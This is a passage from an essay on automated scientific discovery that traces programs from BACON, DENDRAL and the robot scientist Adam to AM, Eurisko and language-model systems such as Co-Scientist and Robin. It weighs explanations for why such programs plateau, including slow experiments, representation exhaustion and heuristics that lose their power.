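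Some real discoveries did start from neat data. Johann Balmer, a Swiss geometry teacher, learned the four wavelengths then known in the hydrogen spectrum at a lecture in 1884. He fitted a formula to those four numbers and correctly predicted further lines, about thirty years before Niels Bohr explained why it worked. Bradshaw and colleagues cited this as pure induction, and it counts against the claim that finding a formula can never be separated from choosing what to look at.

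Simon also tested people on BACON's task. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the distances and periods of the planets without telling them what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. According to their recorded reasoning, they searched mainly among possible functions, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

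The experiment supports BACON as a model of how people look for a formula once they have the right columns of data. It does not rebut the objection from Chalmers and colleagues, and if anything it strengthens it, because the experimenters had chosen the columns for the students too. Kepler wrote that he had worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years by the time he found the law. Four of the 14 students found it during the experiment, which suggests that knowing which two quantities to compare removed most of the difficulty.

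### From BACON.6 to language models

Later programs relaxed some of BACON's limits more than others, starting with its sensitivity to noise. Bradshaw and colleagues credited BACON with only a "modest capacity" to ignore errors in its data, since its rules look for trends and a stray measurement can obscure one. BACON.6 instead started from a general form such as y = ax² + bx + c, set each constant to 1, 0 or −1, and then adjusted the constants in smaller and smaller steps, keeping the combinations that correlated best with the data. Errors did little harm because the program used the data only to test guesses. But the user now had to supply the general form, which earlier versions had built up using their rules.

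Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson introduced at Cornell in 2009, removed that trade-off for small problems. It used a kind of simulated evolution, combining and altering the formulas that did best. Without a list of forms to choose from, it recovered conservation laws from motion-tracking recordings of real pendulums and oscillators, though the researchers still decided which motions to record.

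AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark (2020), tackled formulas with many variables. It trained a neural network on the data, then used the network to look for symmetries and for ways to split an unknown formula into parts with fewer variables. It recovered all 100 equations in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71.

Newer systems use large language models to propose formulas. In LLM-SR, a model writes the skeleton of an equation, as the user did for BACON.6, and an optimiser fits its constants. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar system, LLM-Feynman, rediscovered more than 90 per cent of the Feynman equations. But those equations are in textbooks, so the language model may have seen them in training. Such a model would almost certainly remember Kepler's law too, which BACON could not have done.

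Researchers have designed tests to separate discovery from memory. LLM-SRBench, a benchmark from 2025, rewrites known equations in unfamiliar forms and adds invented terms to others. When the benchmark was released, the best system found the exact formula in 31.5 per cent of cases.

Chen and colleagues instead hid information about the problem in stages. Their benchmark turns 97 physics problems into simulated experiments. The model sets the variables, receives the result, and has up to 100 experiments to find the equation. At the easiest level, it gets a full description of the physical situation. The next level withholds that description, the third also withholds what each variable means, and the hardest replaces names such as m and v with meaningless labels. At the hardest level, a language model has about as little information about the problem as BACON and Simon's students had.

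| Model | Full description | No description | No meanings | No names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

Success falls by about half from the first column to the last. Not all of that drop comes from models losing the cues they need to recall the equation, because a full description also lets a model derive it from physics it understands, which is a legitimate way to do science. The last column is the better measure of discovery from data alone. All three models date from the first half of 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so 31 per cent is not an upper limit. Claude's scores are hard to compare with the others because it had a limit of 5,000 tokens (pieces of text), while the other two had 50,000.

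The number of variables still mattered. Removing the names hardly changed success on problems with four to six variables but sharply reduced it on those with seven to nine. With ten or more, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only with the full description.

The models ran far fewer experiments than BACON, which tried every combination of the values it was given. Even two values for each of ten variables would have required 1,024 experiments. Gemini and o4-mini used about 20 on average in the problems they solved without names, though most of these problems had fewer than ten variables. Chen and colleagues still attributed the failures on large problems partly to poor experimental design. Their simulator calculates each result directly from the true equation, so the scores don't measure how well the models handle noise.

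Automated discovery systems have made the least progress in choosing their own variables. BACON.3 could detect and ignore an irrelevant variable, but it could not propose one that was missing from its input. COPER, a program that Mieczyslaw Kokar described in 1986, could search for additional quantities if no combination of the listed ones gave the right units. This works only when leaving out a quantity makes the units impossible to match. Even the hardest level of Chen and colleagues' benchmark gives the model a list of the quantities it can control and the one it has to predict, so a perfect score would not resolve the objection that Chalmers and colleagues raised against BACON.

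## Did programs that ran real experiments get further?

BACON worked on tables that people had prepared, and Eurisko ran its battles in a simulator. A laboratory experiment can produce a result that nobody put into the program, so a program connected to a laboratory should take longer to run out of discoveries. Several systems since 1965 have been connected to one, and they produced more confirmed new facts than AM or BACON, but each searched a space that people had defined. Their published results also cover too few rounds to show whether the hit rate would have held steady.

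### DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL

DENDRAL used real measurements, but chemists ran the experiments. They broke up a sample with an electron beam in a mass spectrometer, and the program worked from the resulting spectrum.

*DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes how the program first derived constraints from the spectrum, such as groups of atoms that the molecule must or cannot contain. A generator based on one of Lederberg's algorithms then listed, without duplicates, every arrangement of atoms that satisfied these constraints and the rules of chemical bonding. Finally, the program predicted how each candidate would fragment and ranked the candidates by how well they accounted for the observed spectrum.

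The program's predictions depended on chemical knowledge that people encoded by hand. Lederberg showed an early version of the program to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry at Stanford, who quickly saw how little chemistry it contained. Djerassi assigned specialists from his laboratory to help. One, Alan Duffield, worked almost daily with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan to turn Duffield's expertise into rules. Encoding the chemistry took thousands of hours.

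The team wrote Meta-DENDRAL to automate part of this work by finding general rules about which bonds break. Buchanan and his colleagues published its rules for a family of steroids, the ketoandrostanes, in a chemistry journal in 1976. Two years later, Mitchell and Schwenzer published rules that a related program had found for carbon-13 NMR, another technique for analyzing molecules.

A critical history of the project, *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, nevertheless concludes that these programs never derived new knowledge. That seems too harsh if it means that they produced only rules that their programmers had written. The history's more specific criticism is that the rules were of little use. Each set covered only one well-defined class of compounds, so it did not help a chemist with a general identification problem. Meta-DENDRAL also favoured rules that many of its examples supported, and such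 rules rarely distinguish one candidate structure from another.

Demand for DENDRAL itself was limited. Lindsay and colleagues estimated that it made an important contribution only when it left a chemist with perhaps a dozen to a hundred candidate structures. With fewer, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand the problem was still unsolved. The critical history adds that working out a new structure was the one enjoyable part of a natural-products chemist's job, and that the chemist would still need proof from another technique, such as X-ray crystallography. Its author could find only about eight published applications of the project's main structure generator.

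After more than 15 years of academic work, Stanford licensed the programs to a software company. Lindsay and colleagues explained that the ideas had been too well tested to justify further research funding. More spectra were still available, but the program offered little help in choosing which measurement to make next. It also could not improve a nearly correct answer step by step, because a small change in a molecule can greatly change its spectrum.

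### Adam and the yeast genes

Adam, a robot that Ross King's group built at Aberystwyth University in Wales, did choose its own experiments. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes how Adam searched for the genes that encode "orphan enzymes" in baker's yeast. Biochemists thought these enzymes catalyzed certain reactions in yeast but did not know which genes encoded them.

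Adam started from a model of yeast metabolism written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that enzymes convert into one another. For each orphan enzyme, Adam used standard bioinformatics software and databases to propose genes that might encode it. Adam proposed three genes for one of these enzymes, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine.

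Next, Adam used the model to work out what each hypothesis implied. If a gene encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently from ordinary yeast when given certain metabolites. Adam chose the strains and metabolites to test. Its robots took the strains from a freezer, grew them in small wells, and measured how cloudy each well became, usually at least every half hour for up to five days. Software then checked whether the difference between strains was larger than chance would explain. Adam could start more than a thousand of these experiments a day, with a technician to supply materials and remove waste.

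Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the growth tests supported 12 for which there was no earlier evidence. Six of the other eight already had strong support in the scientific literature, but Adam had treated those enzymes as having no known gene because its database was incomplete. Of the remaining two, one looked like an error and the other fell short of statistical significance. The result for one of the six hypotheses supported by the literature was also not statistically significant, so the growth test probably missed a correct answer.

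Growth is only indirect evidence of what an enzyme does, so the researchers purified the proteins made by the three lysine genes and tested them by hand. All three had the activity Adam predicted. The result for one of the genes, YER152C, had the weakest statistical support of the 12 new results.

Of the 14 hypotheses from Adam that were really new, 12 passed. In chip design, Eurisko found about one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates. Most of the gap comes from the difference in their questions, since Adam only had to match genes to enzymes and had database evidence to narrow the choice. Adam's results also come from a single batch of hypotheses, so they can't show whether its hit rate changed over time.

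King and colleagues expected critics to say that the discoveries were implicit in how people had set up the problem. They accepted that the knowledge was "of a modest kind" but argued that it was not trivial, because the lysine result may solve a fifty-year-old puzzle. These genes had escaped notice partly because yeast has duplicated genes with overlapping functions, and separating their effects took systematic measurement.

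People still set the limits of Adam's research. According to the University of Cambridge's 2009 announcement, two of its researchers, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam could not switch to a topic other than the genes for orphan enzymes. When King and colleagues reused Adam's data to investigate a question of their own, they found that most of the strains with a missing gene grew slightly faster than ordinary yeast. This challenged a common assumption that evolution had optimised yeast for rapid growth.

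King's next robot, Eve, screened chemical compounds for possible drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Conventional screening tests every compound in a library. Eve could test some of them, fit a statistical model relating chemical structure to activity, and use the model to choose which compounds to test next. In 2018 the team reported that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. Eve could find only compounds that were in its library and whose activity its test could detect, and a promising compound still needed years of drug development outside the robot.

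### Language models with laboratory partners

Language models widened the range of hypotheses that programs could propose. Adam could only link a gene to an enzyme, whereas a model trained on the biomedical literature can propose a disease mechanism, a drug and a way to test it. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers with laboratory results on two systems built on such models, Google's Co-Scientist and the nonprofit FutureHouse's Robin.

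Co-Scientist runs a group of agents, based on Google's Gemini model, that generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise the best. In its best-known test, José Penadés asked it how certain genetic elements spread antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. His team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out the answer but had not yet published it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the system returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first matched the team's own explanation that the elements acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new hosts.

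The researchers tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered because new answers might have taken years to validate, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The test was therefore a rediscovery, but Co-Scientist could not have remembered the result because it was unpublished.

Co-Scientist did have a strong lead. New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reported that its input included a 2023 paper in which the team had shown that the elements steal viral tails. The researchers then thought an element could only take tails from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later found that it could also use loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything needed for the answer was already in print, but in separate pieces. Co-Scientist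 put the pieces together, perhaps because it left out the same-cell restriction that the researchers had taken for granted.

Other tests produced new laboratory data. Candidate leukaemia drugs that scientists picked from Co-Scientist's suggestions inhibited cancer cells in culture. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two drugs from his own reading, and Co-Scientist suggested three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration.

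Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, whose comments Futurism reproduced, objected that the drugs were already well established as treatments that reduce fibrosis. If he is right, Co-Scientist selected well from known options but did not produce a new idea for treating the disease.

Robin covered more of the discovery loop, because it also analysed the results and used them to propose further experiments. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that the system reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked laboratory tests for them. The test it ranked first measured how well cells from the back of the eye engulf debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers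 on this process and existing treatments, and proposed 30 drugs.

The researchers tested Robin's five highest-ranked candidates. They used fluorescent beads instead of the cell debris Robin had suggested, as the beads were easier to obtain. One drug, Y-27632, made the cells engulf more beads. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.

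Y-27632 is a ROCK inhibitor. People tested ten more drugs in a second round, and the best performer was another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin had used its first results to choose later candidates, so it met Haase's closure condition, though only for two rounds.

Ghareeb and colleagues said nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. But one paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 could help weak eye cells engulf debris, and other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, told The Scientist that people online were calling the idea obvious in retrospect. The team agreed that the idea was not yet a bold leap. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) called both Robin's and Co-Scientist's hypotheses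 "largely straightforward" because they mostly proposed that a particular drug would work for a particular disease.

Robin's later suggestion, KL001, is more likely to be new. This experimental drug alters the cells' daily rhythm, and people have never taken it. In a 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed this way of helping the cells engulf debris. Nature Asia (2026) noted that any treatment Robin found would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

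### Slow tests and wrong tests

An experiment can hold up a discovery loop if it is slow or its results are misleading. More laboratory capacity can help when experiments are slow, but when the results are misleading, it only produces mistakes faster.

Robin's ripasudil result shows how a real experiment can still mislead. Robin's data-analysis agent and a human analysis both found that the drug helped, but the agent reported a 7.5-fold increase in the engulfing of beads, while the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Results like these can depend on which cells the analyst chooses to count. Robin could run ten analyses and look for a consensus, but that offers little protection if all ten make the same mistake. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that the agent relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

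Even if the figure is correct, it only describes cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that this kind of evidence shows only that an AI system, guided by experts, generated candidates that worked under particular laboratory conditions. It doesn't show whether ripasudil preserves anyone's sight, which takes much longer to find out.

The delay from running experiments is becoming more noticeable as ideas get easier to generate. Clinical Laboratory International reported that the *Nature* papers on Robin and Co-Scientist both call for closer links to automated laboratories. Google DeepMind also expects such laboratories to help, but notes that they are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot speed up a cell culture or a chemical reaction.

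R&D World gives an example from research on ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Turning patients' cells into these nerve cells takes about three months, and ageing them takes another eight to twelve weeks. A program that had to wait for each result before planning the next experiment could complete about two rounds a year. With Adam's five-day growth tests, it could complete about 70, and Eurisko's simulated battles took half an hour at most. Running many experiments in parallel lets a program test more candidates in each round but does not shorten the wait for results.

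Experiments this slow also make a plateau hard to recognise. Ten successive rounds of the ALS experiment would take about five years, and in that time a program could produce few discoveries a year even if the success rate of its hypotheses never fell.

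## Did the representation run out?

AM tested its concepts on a computer, so slow lab experiments cannot explain why its discoveries dried up. Lenat and Brown, at a conference in 1983 and in a longer article the next year, proposed that AM had done well because short Lisp programs often happen to express useful mathematics, and that it slowed down as its definitions grew long. Representation exhaustion occurs when useful new concepts can no longer be expressed briefly in a program's language, so the program rarely generates them.

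### Editing short programs

Lenat illustrated the idea with a concept called SetOfSets. AM stored its definition as a small Lisp program that checks whether something is a set and whether every element of it is also a set. In simplified form:

(AND (SET s) (EVERY s SET))

AM could generalise the concept by replacing SET with LIST in both places, which gives a test for lists of lists. Replacing only the second SET would give a test for sets of lists, and deleting the second condition would give back the plain concept of a set. Most small edits to such a short program produce another meaningful concept. AM treated the edited code as a valid definition, made a record for it, and perhaps looked for examples later.

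Lenat concluded that AM had really been searching a space of small Lisp programs, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit no longer succeeded as often.

Lenat published no hit rates for definitions of different lengths. The longer definitions also belonged to areas that AM had created, where its starting heuristics fitted less well. Heuristic decay would produce the same slowdown, so AM's record alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

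Eurisko's chip work is better evidence, because Lenat's team changed the language while staying in one field. The first language described devices in statements such as "put these two materials side by side", and Lenat thought Eurisko had reinvented standard components quickly because that language could describe them in short sentences. The team's basic building block came only after the switch to a language based on conduction paths. The choice of that language also drew on Gibbons's expertise, though, so the gain did not come from brevity alone.

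### The arithmetic of length

A few extra symbols in an expression matter so much because they multiply the number of possible expressions. Suppose a language has 20 primitives, or basic symbols, that can appear anywhere in an expression. It then has 160,000 (20⁴) expressions of length 4 and 25.6 billion (20⁸) of length 8. A program that tests a thousand expressions a second would finish the first group in under three minutes and the second in about 296 days.

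Suppose that four of the eight symbols in the target form a useful unit, and the program gives that unit a name. The language then has 21 symbols, and the target is only five symbols long. There are 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, expressions of that length, which take 68 minutes to test.

Faster hardware helps much less. A computer a thousand times as fast would take about seven hours to test every expression of length 8, but in 296 days it would only reach length 10.

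But a program that names everything it finds makes its own search harder, because every name, useful or not, increases the number of possible expressions. Adding one useless name to the original 20 symbols raises the number of expressions of length 8 from 25.6 billion to 37.8 billion. Adding 20 multiplies the original number by 256.

AM did not list expressions in this way, and most random strings of symbols are not valid Lisp. Its heuristics cut down the options at each step. But unless they left close to one option per step, the number of candidates still grows exponentially with length.

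Naming has its largest effect when a program can name things built from earlier names. The toy program described earlier could compose doubling with itself to get multiplication by four, then compose that with itself, and so on. After ten rounds, the result written out in full contains 1,024 doublings, but each round's definition has only two parts.

### Splitting up the heuristics

Lenat later blamed the length of the code for the failure of his first attempts to have heuristics edit one another. Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and many of these held more than a page of Lisp, so the mismatch was worse than the one that had stopped AM. He had been working on the problem since 1976 but did not consider changing the set of slots until 1979.

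Lenat settled on looking for code that many heuristics shared. For example, many of them printed a message just before they finished. He created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, put the common details into its definition, and moved a shortened version of each print command into the slot. He repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce a high share of valid heuristics again.

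The set of slots had to keep growing for the pieces to stay short. Lenat put the average at about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics, but the ratio could be higher. The 500-hour mathematics run produced seven useful kinds of slot and only eleven valuable heuristics.

Even with short slots, an edit could fail. In one case Eurisko tried to generalise a heuristic by changing AND to OR in its quick check for relevance. The new version passed the quick check much more often but the full check no more often. Eurisko deleted it and eventually adopted a rule against making that change in the conditions of a heuristic. The short slot probably made the cause of the failure easier to identify, because only one small edit could have been responsible.

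The improvement that accompanied the change from 60 lines to 3 is the strongest evidence for representation exhaustion in the early record, but it has two weaknesses. Lenat made many other changes to the program over the same six years. The slots also recorded what each piece of code was for, what format to expect and roughly how long it should take to run, and this information can help a program edit code more sensibly, whatever the code's length. Lenat could have measured the contribution of brevity by cutting the old heuristics into short pieces without labels, but he reported no such trial.

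### The heuristic that AM used once

Haase accepted that Lisp suited mathematics but thought this was only a partial explanation. He noted in 1986 that the first definition of multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting point and the operation of finding a number's divisors was only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both. He gave more weight to the concepts AM defined along the way, above all numbers and primes, because AM used them to express everything that followed.

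The step from sets to numbers depended on an operation called CANONIZE. It took two relations, one broader than the other, and looked for a function f such that the broader relation holds between x and y exactly when the narrower one holds between f(x) and f(y).

AM applied this to lists. The narrow relation was "is equal to" and the broad one was "has the same size as". CANONIZE found that replacing every element with the symbol T makes two lists equal exactly when they have the same size. For example, (a b) and (c d) both become (T T). A list of Ts therefore works as a number, and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for such lists. Lenat, not AM, recognised them as numbers and gave them that name.

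AM never used CANONIZE again. According to Haase, CANONIZE's code recognised only a handful of relations, all based on simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. These changes made sense for AM's original lists, but a row of identical Ts has no internal structure to work on. CANONIZE could not work on its own output, so it failed Haase's closure condition.

This matters because mathematicians repeatedly group things that are the same in some respect, treat each group as a new object, and then group the new objects. Grouping whole numbers by their remainder after division by 12 gives clock arithmetic, and grouping pairs of numbers with the same ratio gives fractions.

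In Cyrano, Haase replaced CANONIZE with an operation that produced the groups themselves. For the same-size relation, one new concept was the class of all five-element lists. Cyrano stored every concept, whether supplied or discovered, as a type in a single network, so a later round could group these classes again. Haase expected Cyrano to reach remainders and fractions this way.

Haase did not show that it would. An early prototype, closely based on Lenat's design, had repeated about half of AM's reported results. The redesigned Cyrano was unfinished, and the discoveries he described were ones he hoped it would make. It could already discard groupings whose classes overlapped too much to distinguish anything. Even so, he expected any such program to search less well as its vocabulary grew, as the burden of extra names would suggest. Closure lets a discovery loop continue but does not ensure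 that it finds anything worthwhile.

Haase's account of CANONIZE explains the lack of a second leap better than it explains AM's general slowdown. AM's other ways of forming concepts often satisfied closure. For example, AM could define the overlap between two concepts as a new concept, which could then overlap with others, and it used this method on the way to discovering the primes.

### Was the space simply full of good concepts?

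If Dietterich was right that AM's space was dense in interesting concepts, almost any search would have succeeded. A brute-force search would still have needed more computation than AM's, but the extra computation would not have grown exponentially. AM's use of Lisp would not have mattered either, because AM mostly combined whole concepts, which would work in any notation, and very rarely edited the inside of a definition.

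He cited as evidence the work of Weimin Shen, then a student at Carnegie Mellon. Shen had written a set of operations and applied them by brute force, without touching the internal code of the starting concepts. In this way, Shen rediscovered addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squaring, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, among others.

Shen's result is strong evidence that much of AM's arithmetic was easy to reach, and it fits Haase's count of steps. But Dietterich's list contains only operations. It does not include the primes or any conjecture about them, the results that made AM famous. Dietterich was still testing his hypothesis when he wrote.

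His point about editing is also weaker than it looks, because a rare edit can matter a great deal. Lenat had supplied AM with a test for whether two lists are equal, and Haase reported that AM generalised it into a test for whether they have the same size. An equality test can work by comparing the first elements and then applying itself to the rest of each list. Without the comparison, it checks only whether both lists end at the same time. AM needed the same-size test to develop the concept of number, so a program that never changed the inside of its definitions would have needed another way to do so.

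The two sides agree on more than Dietterich suggested. Lenat also thought the density of useful concepts was crucial, but he held that it depends on both the operations and the representation. The remaining dispute is over whether AM's operations would have done as well with concepts written in a less convenient language.

The AM code that White_Flame found in 2023 could help settle this. One experiment would keep AM's operations and starting concepts but write the definitions in a much wordier notation. If Lenat and Brown are right, the hit rate should drop sharply, and if Dietterich is right, it should hardly change. Another experiment would apply the operations exhaustively within one area of mathematics and record the length of each definition. If long and short definitions had similar hit rates, that would count against the idea that the representation ran out. To test Haase's view,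 a programmer could replace only CANONIZE and see whether AM then made a second leap.

### Programs that build their own libraries

Later programs automated what Lenat had done by hand for the heuristics. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, writes short programs to solve a set of tasks. It then looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, turns them into named functions, and adds them to its library. It starts the next round of tasks with the larger library, which can shorten solutions that were previously too long to find. A later system, Stitch, extracts such fragments from large collections of programs.

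AM had no comparable step. Its definitions could refer to other concepts by name, as SetOfSets refers to Set, but they still grew to half a page. Library learning shows that a program can shorten its own language without a person choosing the new terms, but the evidence comes from narrow settings in which people supply the tasks and the scoring method.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that the general problem remains unsolved. They call it the vocabulary gap, meaning the difficulty of inventing and keeping new basic concepts instead of recombining those that people have supplied. (They pair it with a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging which new concepts are worth keeping.)

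Their formal criterion asks whether a new concept pays for itself across a family of tasks. For each task, they take the length of the shortest solution that a search can find within a fixed budget, and they count the length as infinite if the search finds none. A new concept must then meet two conditions:

- Amortised compression: the length of the concept's definition plus the total length of the solutions that use the new language is less than the total length of the solutions before.
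- Feasibility extension: at least some tasks that the search could not solve within the budget become solvable.

The earlier arithmetic illustrates both. A search limited to 10 million candidates, with 20 symbols to build them from, covers every expression up to length 5 but not length 6, so the eight-symbol target is out of reach. Once the program has named the four-symbol unit, the target has length 5 and the search finds it. The definition adds four symbols and each use saves three, so by the second use the program has saved more symbols than the definition added.

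As written, however, the first condition doesn't measure compression when the search can't solve every task. If any task was unsolvable before the concept was added, the old total is infinite, so any finite new total is smaller, however little the concept compresses. If a task remains unsolvable, both totals are infinite and the concept fails, even if it is useful on other tasks. Comparing lengths only for tasks that the search can solve both before and after would fix this and keep the idea.

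At least one of AM's modern successors tries to improve the choice of what to explore rather than the representation. In the system from *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), an agent builds a theory from basic definitions, and a language model writes programs that rate how interesting each concept is. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes how the system keeps the programs whose ratings lead the agent to more concepts. If better ratings alone produce more discoveries, the representation could already express useful concepts, and the system was missing them because it chose poorly what to explore.

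### Do language models face the same limit?

AM represented its concepts in Lisp, a general-purpose language, so it could in principle express any concept a computer can calculate with. The next idea could always have been written down, but it was too long for AM's generator to find. Writing general-purpose code is therefore not enough for models to escape the same problem.

The generator has changed most. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code and mathematics which symbols tend to follow which, so it can write pages of working code where AM's edits failed after half a page. If a model has a one-in-two chance of choosing the right symbol at each step, it needs about 256 attempts on average to produce an eight-symbol target, compared with billions for a blind search among 20 symbols. A 30-symbol target would still take about a billion attempts. A good generator greatly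 raises the limit on target length, but the limit falls again in areas where its training gives little guidance.

Models can also name things and build on them. A coding agent can write a function, save it in a file and call it later. It can also prove a lemma, an intermediate result, and use that lemma in the next proof. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a 2026 comment article in *Nature*, mentions AI suggesting such auxiliary results to connect what mathematicians know with what they still need to show. These systems routinely satisfy Haase's closure condition.

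The best evidence that length alone no longer stops automated systems comes from formal mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the longest proof in mathematical history, in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. AM got stuck on definitions half a page long. This proof is too long for anyone to handle as a single expression, but it is manageable because it consists of named definitions and lemmas that later steps can use.

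In the same example, mathematicians had already proved the classification and invented the concepts needed to state it. Axiom likewise describes its algebraic geometry library as based on decades of human scholarship. These achievements show that AI systems can work with an enormous vocabulary of concepts, but they are weak evidence that the systems can invent one.

Cao and Yang propose a stricter test. A model that has never seen any mathematics and has no concept of number sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. To pass, it must form the concept for itself and then use it elsewhere. They say no current system would pass. AM came oddly close with CANONIZE, which took it from lists of the same size to something that behaved like a number. But Lenat had given it bags, collections that can contain the same item more than once, and he later admitted that these are the natural way to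 represent what arithmetic works on. He therefore attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic.

The test is hard to run on today's models because their training data are full of numbers. Cao and Yang's negative answer is a judgement rather than an experimental result. They also cite analyses which found that language models' research ideas are narrow and mostly combine existing ones. That is some evidence of a vocabulary gap, but human researchers combine existing ideas too, and a new combination can become a basic concept once people name it and keep using it.

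They also cite a more formal argument by Avestimehr and colleagues that if retraining never extends the range of things a system can generate, the system cannot discover anything outside that range. This range is rarely the obstacle for a language model, which usually gives every string of symbols some chance, however small. The practical obstacle is the number of attempts needed, which again depends on the length of the string.

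A more practical experiment would follow an AI agent through a long series of related problems. One copy of the agent would keep the functions, definitions and lemmas it had invented, a second would lose them after each problem, and a third would get a library written by experts. If the first copy increasingly outperformed the second, the vocabulary it had invented would be helping it solve problems. If it also kept up with the third as the problems became less familiar, representation exhaustion would be a poor reason to expect a plateau.

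## Did the heuristics lose their power?

Before Lenat blamed the length of AM's definitions, he blamed its heuristics, which he had written for sets but AM later had to use on numbers. In 1982 he turned this explanation into a general theory and gave figures for AM's decline. Of the first 200 concepts AM defined, 125 (62.5 per cent) were acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had names for them and AM made non-trivial conjectures about them. Of the next 300, only 29 (just under 10 per cent) were acceptable.

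This is one of the few measurements of a plateau from any early discovery program. Lenat's standard may exaggerate the decline because it counted good concepts as failures if nobody had already named them, and such concepts are probably more common far from a program's starting point.

### Why hindsight goes out of date

A heuristic records what would have helped in the past, so it is worth following only if new situations resemble old ones. Lenat expressed this as a function, Appropriateness(action, situation), and assumed its value changes little over time or when either input changes slightly. He admitted this was a simplification but thought it was often useful to act as if it were true.

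He then imagined plotting the usefulness of one heuristic across many fields. The curve is typically positive over some range, negative just outside it, and zero far away, where the heuristic never applies. For example, drawing a diagram is a good way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but it often misleads in real analysis, the study of functions and limits. Hand-drawn functions are usually smooth, so the diagram suggests properties the conjecture never assumed. A heuristic can therefore do the most harm in fields close to its own, where it still seems to apply.

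Number theory was such a field for AM. One of AM's heuristics was to loosen any test that things rarely pass, and it had led AM from equality to the same-size test, and so to numbers. Lenat judged the same heuristic worse than useless in number theory. He did not explain why, but a property of numbers is often interesting because it is rare. Few numbers are perfect squares, and a looser test that most numbers passed would lose most of what is worth knowing about squares.

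AM also had no heuristics specific to numbers. The definition of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, led back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to set union, the first concept in the chain with its own heuristics. AM defined numbers that are both odd and even. It also conjectured that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three consecutive odd numbers that are all prime, but it did not grasp the reason, which is that any three consecutive odd numbers include a multiple of 3.

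Lenat expected every new field to need its own heuristics. He thought a new field could arise from an invention, a technique, a newly observed phenomenon or a concept nobody had singled out before. The aeroplane, for instance, made most advice about long-distance travel obsolete but reinforced the rule about distrusting printed timetables. In a 1980 draft of the paper, Lenat wrote that a program with fixed heuristics would make useful discoveries at a gradually declining rate.

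### What extra heuristics did for AM

Lenat tested the theory by restarting AM after its 200th concept with one extra heuristic. The first steered AM away from conjectures linking primes and addition, because all of those so far had been useless. AM found the same 29 good concepts, but 260 poor ones instead of 271. The second, more general heuristic favoured conjectures linking a concept to the operations in its definition, such as primes to division. AM found 27 good concepts and 220 poor ones, raising the share of good concepts to 11 per cent.

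Lenat concluded that AM would have needed a few tens of new heuristics to keep its original hit rate. The arithmetic supports this estimate. If 20 heuristics each had the same proportional effect as the general one, the hit rate would return to about 62 per cent, but AM would find only about seven good concepts, along with four poor ones. Heuristics that prune candidates save time without adding discoveries. Both of Lenat's pruning heuristics also count against one of AM's best-known results, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

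A trial in plane geometry is better evidence that the heuristics lost their power. After Lenat added a few dozen geometric concepts, AM soon began to produce mostly useless results there too. Heuristics specific to geometry delayed this decline even though AM still wrote its definitions in the same language, so the representation cannot have been the whole problem. Lenat did not report how long the delay lasted.

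### Rule H12 and what Eurisko learned from it

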